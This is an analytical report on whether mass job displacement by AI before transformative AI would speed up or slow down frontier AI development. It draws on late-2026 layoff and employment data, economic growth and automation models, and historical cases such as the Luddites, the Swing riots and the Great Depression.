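# Would Mass Job Loss Before Transformative AI Speed Up or Slow Down Frontier AI Development?

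## The question and what it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) could put large numbers of people out of work before it changes society as deeply as many of its developers expect. It isn't obvious whether such job loss would slow the development of more capable systems or speed it up. Voters might press governments to restrain AI companies, and people who lose their wages would buy less from the firms that pay for AI. But employers that replace staff with software would send AI companies part of what they used to pay in wages, and governments short of tax revenue would have reasons to want their fastest-growing industry to grow faster.

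Most of the debate about AI and work is over how many jobs will be lost and how soon. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sorts the participants into the "alarmed", who expect AI to replace much white-collar labor within about a decade, the "patient", who expect the change to take several decades, and the "excited", who expect more new work than lost work. All three groups treat progress in AI as the cause and jobs as the effect. This report is about how job losses would in turn affect progress in AI, if the alarmed are at least partly right.

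### Transformative AI, displacement, development and deployment

Transformative AI usually means AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky gave this definition in 2016, while running the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It is based on AI's effects, so a very capable model that nobody uses isn't transformative.

Mass job loss before transformative AI is at least a coherent possibility, even if AI puts a fifth of the workforce out of work, because unemployment alone doesn't make an industrial revolution. About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, and the economy that eventually rehired them was recognizably the old one. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) describes a sequence in which certain occupations lose jobs first, broader displacement then strains tax revenue,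 and only in the long run do machines do most of the valuable work. These stages may overlap, and toward the upper end of the losses considered here, it becomes hard to tell whether they come before the transformation or during it.

Displacement means the loss of jobs, or of hiring that would have happened, because AI does the work. A graduate whom no firm hires because AI now does the junior tasks is displaced, but a programmer laid off to pay for data centers is not. Companies may well blame AI in both cases, which complicates the layoff figures below.

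Frontier development is the research, training and computing build-up that produce models more capable than any before. Deployment is the use of existing models in firms, governments and homes. A law that restricts either one could fairly be described as a crackdown on AI. For example, a law requiring a human radiologist to read every scan would restrict deployment. Hospitals could no longer replace their radiologists, but AI companies could still train better models. A cap on the computing power used in any single training run would restrict development. It would hold back the next model, but hospitals could still replace radiologists with the models they already have.

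People lose their jobs to AI when it is deployed. Someone who wants those jobs back has good reason to ask for rules on deployment, or for compensation (policy that makes up for lost income, such as unemployment benefits), but no immediate reason to ask for a cap on training runs. Tawil's list of likely government responses to severe job loss fits this pattern: selectively slowing adoption, creating work, matching people to it and redistributing the gains. So does a scenario by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, which Cameron describes in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. In it, regulation and public skepticism keep AI from spreading everywhere, and the effects on jobs stay manageable. The scenario is about adoption and leaves open how capable the best models become in the meantime.

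The two affect each other, though. Hospitals that aren't allowed to replace radiologists will pay less for AI that reads scans, which leaves AI companies with less revenue to spend on training. How much this matters depends on whether a company funds its next model from current sales or from investment based on what it is expected to earn later. A narrow rule for one profession would have little effect on training, but a wide set of such rules might have much of the effect of a training cap, more slowly and without anyone having voted for a cap.

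### What frontier development needs

Frontier development depends on compute (the computing power used to train and run models), money, skilled people and legal permission. Job loss could move each of them up or down:

- Compute would grow if employers' demand for AI workers led companies to order more chips and data centers, and would shrink if angry communities refused to host the buildings.
- Money would flow in if savings on wages became AI revenue, and would dry up if jobless consumers stopped spending and a recession scared off investors.
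- Skilled people would be easier to recruit if other employers were laying off engineers, and harder to find in later years if nobody had hired and trained the beginners.
- Legal permission would narrow if backlash, meaning public anger that turns into concrete demands to restrict or punish, reached the laws on training, and would widen if governments came to see AI as their best source of growth or as a race with China that they couldn't afford to lose.

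These inputs are only partly substitutes for one another. Money buys compute and attracts researchers, and better training methods get more out of the same chips. But money can't make an illegal training run legal, at least in the country that forbids it. A modest fall in revenue and a modest tightening of the law are therefore not comparable setbacks, and the answer depends on which input job loss would change and by how much.

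The effect also depends on how much the industry is investing when the job losses begin. Goldman Sachs economists put worldwide AI-related capital spending (investment in long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips) at more than $1 trillion for 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 percent of the country's output. Not all of this spending goes to frontier development, since the same data centers also run existing models. Still, an industry investing this much could lose a good deal of money before it had to stop training, though it also has a great deal of outside financing that could be withdrawn.

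### Three sizes of shock

"Mass job loss" can mean very different things, and a society that shrugs at one may not shrug at another. Three sizes will serve throughout:

- In the small shock, losses stay within some occupations, such as customer service or graphic design, and the national unemployment rate barely moves.
- In the medium shock, unemployment rises by two percentage points.
- In the large shock, unemployment reaches 10 to 20 percent.

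J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) gives the official U.S. count of 6.9 million unemployed at a rate of 4.0 percent, which implies a labor force of roughly 172 million. The medium shock would add about 3.5 million people to the unemployed, and the large one between 10 and 28 million. Since the Second World War, the U.S. rate has reached 10 percent only for short stretches, in 1982 and 1983, in October 2009 and in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each time, people could expect most of the jobs to come back, which they couldn't count on with displacement.

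The speed of job loss matters as well as its size. A two-point rise in unemployment within a year would look like a recession, while the same rise over eight years might look like ordinary turnover. There is some reason to expect the faster rise. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research in which up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses fall in the first year of a recession, presumably because firms are already cutting jobs then and can reorganize around the machines they own. A recession could therefore turn a small shock into a medium one without any new advance in AI.

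### Displacement in late 2026

The national figures show nothing like the medium shock. US unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs, where analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the rate fell because some 178,000 people left the labor force. Over the year the labor force shrank by a million. People who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed, so displacement could grow for some time without raising the unemployment rate. But the economist Carl Weinberg, whom Rainey quotes, took the report as a sign of full employment, with firms short of people to hire.

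Layoff announcements are more direct evidence, because companies give reasons for them. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas has tracked AI as a reason since 2023, and its monthly count varies widely. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, according to Lichtenberg, and 20,992 in November, according to the Chinese finance site CFi.CN in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The total for the first eleven months of the year was 142,393, about a fifth of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. AI's share of cuts rose even more steeply, because cuts for all reasons fell by 41 percent over the same period, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

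More kinds of companies now give this reason, too. In November they included insurers and consumer-product makers, "not just technology companies", according to Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm, quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, roughly in line with Challenger's running total of about 193,000 to the same month. Both rely on what companies choose to announce, and Lichtenberg points out that Goldman's figure leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The counts can also be too high. Kate Fortmueller, a labor researcher whom Cameron quotes, thinks executives often use AI as a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Other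 cuts pay for AI without AI taking over the work, as with the programmer above. Goldman's economists modeled the net effect and, as of June 2026, put it at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, which is small relative to the country's labor force of 172 million.

If AI reduces employment mostly by preventing new hiring, the effect should appear as a gap between the number of jobs that exist and the number expected. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes an estimate of this gap for white-collar work by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US. Extending the growth path of 2005 to 2019 gives 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the economy's actual total of about 31.9 million. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US counts Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among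 its partners, so the estimate is unlikely to reflect hostility to the industry.

It is unclear how much of the gap is displacement. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic's hiring spree as other possible causes. The timing supports these explanations for at least the early part of the decline. White-collar employment peaked in April 2023, only five months after the release of ChatGPT, and Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the cuts began long before AI threatened widespread losses. Even if AI caused the whole gap and every missing worker were unemployed, the 1.5 million people would be less than one percent of the labor force, which is under half of the medium shock.

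The most careful evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, through June 2026, and ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could do. It finds no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the first group is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the second (89 percent of its old level instead of 110), which is the paper's headline figure. The same measure was 15 percent a year earlier. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young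 people. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors don't claim that AI caused the gap. It remains when they exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which is evidence against two of the obvious alternative explanations, a downturn in tech and higher interest rates. But the gap shrinks once they account for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do.

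Other research is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, reports that some studies have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. But Tawil notes that other reputable sources dispute AI's impact on the labor market, and Brynjolfsson and his coauthors themselves say that studies using different data and methods have had varied results.

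The small shock may have begun for young Americans in exposed jobs. The medium one has not, and no country has ever gone through the large one because of AI. Nobody has seen how frontier development changes when a tenth or a fifth of the workforce is unemployed and blames the technology, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from economic models, earlier machines that displaced particular trades, elections after factory closures, surveys about hypothetical futures, and the politics of losses that are still small. Extrapolating from this last source is risky, even though it concerns AI itself, because a government that can live with fewer openings for graduates might act quite differently with 20 million people out of work.

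## What economic models predict about investment in AI

Economists can model how firms and investors would respond to mass job loss. Few of these models directly address the pace of AI research, but they isolate forces that would raise or lower investment in AI once jobs start to disappear, and show the conditions under which each force would matter.

### How saved wages could pay for AI

When software replaces an employee, part of the saved wage goes to the AI supplier, and the employer keeps the rest as profit or passes it on to customers through lower prices. The supplier can spend its part on training a better model, which can then replace more employees.

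Suppose AI replaces 5 million workers who each earned $100,000 a year. Employers save $500 billion a year in wages, and if AI suppliers capture 20 percent of that, their revenue rises by $100 billion a year. Five million people are about 3 percent of the American labor force, so if none of them found other work, this would be somewhat worse than the medium shock. At the same wage and share, the large shock would raise suppliers' revenue by between $200 billion and $560 billion a year.

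The 20 percent captured share is an assumption, and the gain would be $25 billion at 5 percent and $250 billion at 50 percent. A supplier with no close competitor could charge almost as much as the worker used to earn. Several suppliers with equally good models would bid the price down toward the cost of running them, and employers would keep most of the savings.

Suppliers can't spend all of this revenue on research, because they also have to pay for the chips and electricity that do the work of 5 million people. If running costs take half of the $100 billion, $50 billion remains for training, or about a twentieth of the AI capital spending that Goldman Sachs economists expect worldwide in 2026. That is a real contribution, but it wouldn't transform the industry's finances unless the job losses were much larger or the suppliers' share much higher.

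### Growth models with reinvestment

*GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, extends this loop to the world economy. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. These produce "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Some of it goes to training and the rest to running AI systems. The size of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the compute left for running determines how many "digital workers" do them. Output rises, and part of it goes back into chips and research. The tasks AI can't yet do limit how much output can grow, much as a hospital with instant diagnoses but too few nurses can't treat many more patients.

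The loop is very strong under the model's default assumptions. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the best level of investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that if it could do all their work. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast review of the model, reports that world output grows by 23 percent in 2027 in the model's default scenario.

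These figures are the choices a benevolent planner would make in GATE, not a forecast of what investors will do. The planner knows that AI will eventually automate everything and invests on behalf of a single household that represents everyone. The model has no wages or prices, so it leaves out people spending less after they lose their pay and firms keeping workers because wages have fallen.

Job loss itself enters GATE only through the user's choice to assume that displaced workers either all move to tasks AI can't do or all leave work for good. If they leave, the remaining human tasks are short of workers, so output is lower at any given level of automation and there is less to reinvest. The shortage also makes automating those tasks more valuable, so the effect on investment could go either way. Automation drives AI progress in GATE, while unemployment reduces output, so a society that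 quickly found displaced workers new jobs would have more to spend on AI.

An optional part of the model suggests that job losses could also affect investment by giving investors information. In this part, the planner doesn't know whether automation will stall before it reaches every task. Each time AI passes a point where a pessimistic forecast had it stalling, the planner discards that forecast and has more reason to invest. Real investors might well treat layoffs as similar evidence that AI can do the work, and so invest more long before the saved wages arrived as revenue. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model that works in the opposite direction, using AI companies' capital spending to estimate the productivity boom they must be expecting.

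In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) also study reinvestment, but they take the pace of AI progress as given. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can do every task humans can do. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them and assume that the limit of what machines can handle rises at a steady rate, as in Moore's law, regardless of what happens in the economy. Their model therefore can't show whether job loss speeds up or slows down frontier development, but it shows how much capital an economy builds around the AI it has.

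If AI never reaches the hardest tasks and automates the others gradually, output grows by about 2 percent a year, as it has in rich countries for a century. If AI can do everything within 20 years, growth settles at 18 percent. High saving sustains this growth. With the paper's parameter values, its formula for the long-run savings rate gives 56 percent of output. People save so much because machines that can do all the work can also operate other machines, so the returns to building more of them don't fall. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts the 18 percent with a forecast by economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add 0.71 percent to American productivity over a decade. Acemoglu doubts that AI will soon manage tasks without clear measures of success, such as diagnosing a patient or teaching a class. If he is right, there will be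 much less output to reinvest, and presumably much less job loss.

Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario is the closest to mass job loss before transformative AI. AI takes over a large share of tasks within a few years, but humans keep doing a long tail of tasks, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse, then start growing again around the ninth year, when the stock of capital has caught up. In an extension of the model, compute is a separate kind of capital that can't be made out of existing factories and trucks. After a sudden burst of automation, compute is scarce and earns a higher return than other capital, so at first all new investment goes into it.

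Another of their results complicates this case for acceleration. Once AI can automate more tasks than the existing capital stock can perform, and labor is no longer scarce, more capable AI adds nothing to output until there is more capital to put it to use. It would follow that investors in such an economy should build data centers to run existing models before developing better ones. But the same chips can also train new models, and the conclusion weakens if better AI also speeds up research. In a separate extension where it does, growth accelerates without limit once machines do enough of both research and production.

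### Cheaper workers

Before automating a task, a firm compares the price of the software with the wage, and displaced workers who need new jobs push wages down. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) builds a growth model around this comparison. In the model, innovation either automates existing tasks or creates new ones in which people have an advantage, depending on which is more profitable. As machines take over tasks, labor becomes cheaper, which makes further automation less profitable and creating new tasks for people more profitable. The economy therefore tends to return to a balance between the two.

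The balance isn't guaranteed. In the 2016 working-paper version, Acemoglu and Restrepo show that machines end up doing everything if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run. In a brief for MIT, they also allow that the balancing force may be too weak to explain past stability.

There is good evidence for the opposite effect, that a shortage of workers speeds up automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared countries by how fast their workforces aged between 1993 and 2014, because aging leaves factories short of the middle-aged and younger workers who do most manual production. Aging alone explains about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption. When the ratio of older to younger workers rose by 10 percentage points, a country added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers. The average increase over the period was 3 per thousand. The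 result is very similar when based on past birth rates, which robots can't have influenced. Aging countries also patented and exported more automation technology, so the shortage affected what companies invented as well as what they bought. If this works in reverse, a surplus of displaced workers should reduce the incentive to develop AI as well as to deploy it.

A surplus of workers may not slow automation as much as a shortage speeds it up. MIT News, reporting on the same research, distinguishes firms that automate because they can't find workers from firms that automate to cut costs, and notes that robots displaced more workers in the United States than in Germany. Employers evidently don't need a shortage to automate. AI suppliers also sell worldwide, so if wages fell in the United States, employers in Japan and South Korea would still be short of staff and willing to pay for AI.

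Lower wages would protect jobs where AI is only slightly cheaper than the worker, but would do little for jobs where AI is already far cheaper. Suppose AI does a $100,000 job for $30,000. If the wage drops by 10 percent, the employer's saving falls from $70,000 to $60,000, and the employer still automates. If AI does the job for $95,000, the same drop makes the human cheaper, and the AI provider loses the sale.

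The effect on frontier development could be larger than this suggests. The revenue from a more capable model depends on the wages of workers whom current models can't replace. If displaced office workers retrain as electricians and nurses and drive down pay in those occupations, the potential revenue from a model that could do that work falls before anyone builds it. But falling wages would stop development only if they fell faster than the price of AI.

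### Fewer customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why automation might not slow down even if displaced workers buy less, the firms that replaced them lose sales as a result, and every firm can see this coming.

Their basic model has one industry with N identical firms, which each decide once what share of their workers to replace. Wages are fixed, and the owners spend none of their profits on the industry's own product. Replacing a worker saves the firm *s*, the wage minus the price of AI, though each further replacement is harder than the last (a parameter *k* measures how much harder). Each replacement also costs the industry some sales:

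ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here *w* is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's product, and η is the share of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits. With the paper's illustrative values, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3, the industry loses 35 cents of sales for every dollar of wages cut.

The firm that cuts the job bears only its own part of this loss, ℓ/N, and its competitors bear the rest. It therefore replaces workers up to the share (s − ℓ/N)/k, whereas firms acting together would stop at (s − ℓ)/k. For example, suppose there are seven firms, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, and *k* equals the wage. Each firm replaces 65 percent of its workers, although their combined profits would be highest at 35 percent. If the laid-off workers kept spending as before, the firms would replace 70 percent. Lost demand therefore reduces automation by only five percentage points,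 and with hundreds of firms the reduction nearly disappears.

In this model, job loss makes both workers and owners poorer, while firms keep buying almost as much AI as before. Better AI increases these losses because each firm produces more in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, and none succeeds when all do the same.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of their assumptions. Falling wages make firms less eager to automate but don't remove the problem. Spending by owners can remove it, but with the values above, they must spend at least half of their savings on the industry's product. Spending on data centers also adds to demand, but it goes to builders, chipmakers and power companies, and may not reach the businesses where displaced workers used to shop.

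The model's restriction to a single period is a more serious limitation for this question. No firm in the model runs out of cash, and no bank stops lending. If lost demand did slow AI development, it would most likely do so through a recession in which customers couldn't afford new software and investors stopped financing its suppliers. The model includes neither such a recession nor AI development.

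The earlier example can include a rough version of the demand effect. If each dollar of lost wages cuts consumer spending by 35 cents, $500 billion in lost wages cuts it by $175 billion. If workers would have spent all their lost pay and replace 30 percent of it, spending falls by $350 billion. Suppose AI suppliers lose 10 cents of sales for each dollar consumers stop spending, because struggling businesses cancel subscriptions and buy less advertising and cloud computing. The table shows the resulting change in suppliers' yearly revenue, and all its figures are illustrative.

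| Share of saved wages captured by AI suppliers | No lost spending | $175 billion lost | $350 billion lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | +$25 billion | +$7.5 billion | −$10 billion |
| 10 percent | +$50 billion | +$32.5 billion | +$15 billion |
| 20 percent | +$100 billion | +$82.5 billion | +$65 billion |
| 40 percent | +$200 billion | +$182.5 billion | +$165 billion |

Suppliers gain more than they lose in every case but one. With a 20 percent share and the larger loss of spending, they would have to lose 29 cents of sales per dollar, almost three times the assumed rate, before displacement cost them money. With a 5 percent share, losing 7 cents would be enough. Competition among AI suppliers therefore matters at least as much as consumer spending. If rival companies sell similar models at close to running cost, mass job loss could leave them with little new money for research and a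 weaker economy to sell to.

### The case for slower adoption

Several economists have found reasons for a government to slow automation that don't depend on sympathy for the workers. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) starts from the facts that people who lose their jobs take a long time to find new work and can't borrow much in the meantime. Firms ignore that their layoffs reduce workers' incomes when those workers have nothing to fall back on. In the quantitative version of the model, the best pace of automation is considerably slower than the one firms choose, and slowing down raises welfare by 4 percent. Important gains remain even with generous social insurance, so compensating workers doesn't fully replace slowing automation.

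*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the adoption of a new technology that could be misused or cause other harms. In the model, society learns how serious these harms are only over time, so it should adopt the technology gradually at first. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

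In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that cared only about wages would leave automation alone for the first 14 years and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually forgo almost all of the output it could have had.

These results are recommendations for governments, and they are poor guides to what governments will do because none of the models includes elections, lobbying or foreign rivals. The models also disagree on the recommendation, since GATE's planner also maximizes welfare but would have multiplied investment in AI. Much of that disagreement comes from different assumptions about income. GATE's single household shares in everything AI produces, while the displaced workers in Beraja and Zorzi's model have to live on what they can earn and borrow.

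The proposals also target deployment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor taxing each task a firm automates by the amount of sales its competitors lose as a result. A universal basic income wouldn't change the pace of automation in their model, because firms would receive the extra spending whether they automated or not. In the seven-firm example, the tax is $30,000 a year for each replaced worker who earned $100,000, and it reduces automation from 65 to 35 percent. Training would remain legal, but if prices stayed the same, AI suppliers would lose nearly half their sales to the industry, leaving them less money to develop the next model.

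## How past automation shocks affected invention and adoption

The models above leave out politics, so they can't show how governments react when machines replace workers, but earlier automation shocks give some idea. Those shocks also show that protest could slow the adoption of existing machines (the counterpart of AI deployment today) without affecting invention much (the nearest counterpart of frontier development).

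### Frey's argument about rulers

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that for most of history, rulers had little to gain from machines that replaced workers and much to fear from the workers, who might riot or rebel. So rulers tended to take the workers' side. In a story that Frey retells, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for the stocking frame, a knitting machine, in 1589 because it would turn her subjects into beggars.

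Frey argues that Britain industrialized first because its rulers came to support mechanization. Merchants and manufacturers who profited from machines had gained influence in Parliament, and rivalry with other states made it dangerous to fall behind in trade or war. Twentieth-century workers had votes and unions, so they could have resisted far more effectively than their ancestors, but they mostly didn't because new machines raised their pay and the welfare state helped some of those who lost out. Frey worries that workers who see no share of the gains from AI will now use the power that earlier machine breakers lacked.

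The Marxist historian Hobsbawm (1952) had already given the state much the same role in *The machine breakers*. Most of the British public sympathized with the machine breakers, including many small employers who feared their larger rivals, and innovating manufacturers prevailed because the central government backed them. But earlier, when weavers in the west of England rioted in 1726 and 1727, ministers regretted that employers had antagonized them with arrests, and Parliament approved a collective agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted.

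### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery. The National Archives' *Record revealed* describes them as people who had spent years learning a craft and who also petitioned, demonstrated and wrote to officials. Their grievances differed by region, and only the Yorkshire movement is a clear case of displacement. According to History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites*, the core of that movement was the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand and were losing their work to gig mills and shearing frames. Hobsbawm argues that knitters in the Midlands practised what he calls "collective bargaining by riot", breaking frames of any age to force employers to concede on wages rather than to resist new machinery.

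A statute of 1551 banned gig mills, and the croppers asked Parliament to enforce it. But Parliament suspended the statute, and in 1809 repealed it. After the Luddite attacks began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811, the government eventually deployed 12,000 soldiers, more than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. In February 1812 the Home Secretary proposed making frame-breaking a capital crime. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, one member of the House of Commons objected that a harsher penalty would achieve little when the Luddites were so loyal to one another that the authorities hadn't caught a single one.

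On 20 March 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, a temporary law due to expire in March 1814, which made frame breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men under other laws, for murder, robbery and an attack on a mill. Parliament replaced the 1812 act before it expired and made transportation the penalty, but brought back the death penalty in 1817.

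Adoption went ahead in Yorkshire. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) reports that between 1806 and 1817 the number of gig mills there rose from 5 to 72, and the number of shears worked by machinery from 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work at all. The shearmen of Wiltshire, who did the same job, had resisted the machines more successfully. They burned barns and destroyed mills in 1802. According to an 1816 petition, Trowbridge had no gig mills or frames during the war with France, but their number was now "Increasing Every Day". The violence seems to have delayed adoption in the town by about a dozen years.

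Hobsbawm explains why resistance usually failed. Employers tended to introduce machines in good years, when the people they displaced could find other work. By the next slump, new workers were running the machines, and the displaced workers could only attack the machines from outside. AI may not follow this pattern. The research cited earlier suggests that most automation-related job losses come in recessions, so people may lose their jobs to AI when other work is hard to find.

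There is little sign that the Luddites slowed invention, and resistance by skilled workers sometimes encouraged it. In the 1820s, cotton manufacturers faced repeated strikes by the men who ran their spinning mules, so they asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a mule that could run without them. Roberts patented one in 1825.

### The Captain Swing riots of 1830

The Captain Swing riots are the best-measured case. Threshing, which separates grain from husks, had provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine increased output per worker fivefold, and a water-powered one tenfold. After a poor harvest, laborers in Kent began to riot in August 1830, and the unrest grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

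Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830 for mentions of the machines, which they found mostly in farm advertisements, and added machines listed in official farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 26.1 percent of those with a machine and 13.6 percent of those without.

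That comparison could mislead in either direction, since farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, and something else may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay soils. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none. Both kinds were about equally peaceful before 1830. In 1830 the parishes without heavy soil became much more violent, most plausibly because of the machines.

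With this method, each additional machine led to an estimated 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler analysis. The larger figure may overstate the effect per machine, because advertisements mentioned machines in only 11 percent of the parishes where rioters attacked one. If the search missed a similar share everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and the effect per real machine is closer to 0.7 riots, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

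The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town as in the other half, apparently because laborers there could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which laborers used to graze a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample.

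The authorities disagreed about how to respond. *The Swing Riots in Norfolk, 1830*, on The Peel Web, reproduces a notice in which local magistrates blamed the disturbances mainly on threshing machines and low pay, and asked farmers to stop using the machines. The magistrates also recommended a wage of 10 shillings a week, according to Norfolk Record Office's *'He will have the Dance of Swing'* (2022). Sir Jacob Astley, a landowner whose house seemed likely to be attacked on 22 November, signed a resolution on 26 November not to use threshing machines on his land. The Spectator reported that a crowd threw stones at him on his way to the meeting.

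The national government took the other side. The Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, sent magistrates a sharp circular stating that machines deserved the same legal protection as any other property. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, though most of the condemned escaped execution. Norfolk Record Office puts the national totals at nine hanged and 450 transported to Australia. In September 1831 the radical member Henry Hunt told the Commons it would be best to prohibit threshing machines, because labor was so cheap that people could do the work for less. According to Hansard, Joseph Hume replied that if so, farmers would give up the machines for their own advantage. Hunt then denied that he had meant a ban.

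Yet Hobsbawm considers the laborers' campaign the most effective of all, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported in a working paper that both adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. Their 2020 article concentrates on the causes of the riots and doesn't repeat this result, so the result deserves less weight than the rest of the evidence.

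Farmers' reasons for holding back are also unclear. Some must have feared arson. A farmer near Salisbury lost his entire premises to fire in 1831 as he was about to use a new threshing machine. Others may have found laborers cheap enough, which was Hume's point and is the balancing force in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Many had never been enthusiastic about the machines. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers were leaving theirs in the open for the crowds to destroy. Hobsbawm doubts that anyone can separate the effect of the riots from this quiet sympathy among employers.

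The drop in patenting is the only evidence from these cases that protest held back invention. But the drop was among people living in the affected areas, and an engineer in a county without protests could still improve the threshing machine. Farmers could buy the better version later, as they did once portable steam engines spread mid-century.

The episode fits poorly with Frey's argument, because the national government firmly supported the use of the machines and the laborers still got years of relief from them. Their use on a Norfolk farm depended on whether the local magistrate would protect the farm and whether the owner thought the machine was worth the risk.

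### The 1930s

The Great Depression is the only case as severe as the large shock. Many people wrongly blamed machines for it, and federal law restricted the use of machines for a time.

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let each industry draw up a code of conduct that the government would enforce. The National Recovery Administration's *Code of fair competition for cotton textile industry* (1934), which President Roosevelt approved in July 1933, limited mills to two 40-hour shifts a week. Later orders in the agency's *Codes of Fair Competition* further limited machine hours for makers of wide bed sheets and certain yarns. The steel code restricted new capacity. These rules were meant to stop overproduction, prop up prices and spread the remaining work, and they applied equally to old and new machines. The Supreme Court struck the act down in May 1935.

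American research grew throughout the Great Depression. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, reports that research and development employed 6,274 people in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. DuPont developed nylon in these years, and Philo Farnsworth worked on television with venture capital. Chemists and engineers generally kept their jobs while construction workers lost theirs.

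Productivity also grew quickly. Technical progress is usually measured by total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined. Idle factories make this measure understate technical progress, so the choice of years matters. Earlier estimates stopped in 1937, when one worker in seven was still unemployed. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, measured from 1929 to 1941 instead and found growth of 2.27 percent a year in the private economy, which he considered the fastest of any comparable period.

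Other economic historians dispute the ranking. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) allowed more fully for workers' rising education and got 1.86 percent for the same years, below the 1.98 percent of 1948 to 1960 and the 2.21 percent of 1960 to 1973. Their figure is still well above the 1.3 percent average for 1899 to 1941. Whether or not progress was fastest in that decade, mass unemployment clearly didn't stop it.

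Unemployment may not have caused the progress. Field also credits public works such as roads and dams, and the electrification of factories, which had mostly happened in the 1920s. The comparison with AI is also limited because frontier development needs enormous amounts of new equipment, while a research laboratory in the 1930s mostly needed money for salaries. Private capital and hours worked hardly grew between 1929 and 1941. A similar decade might help researchers find better ways to train models while making data centers much harder to build.

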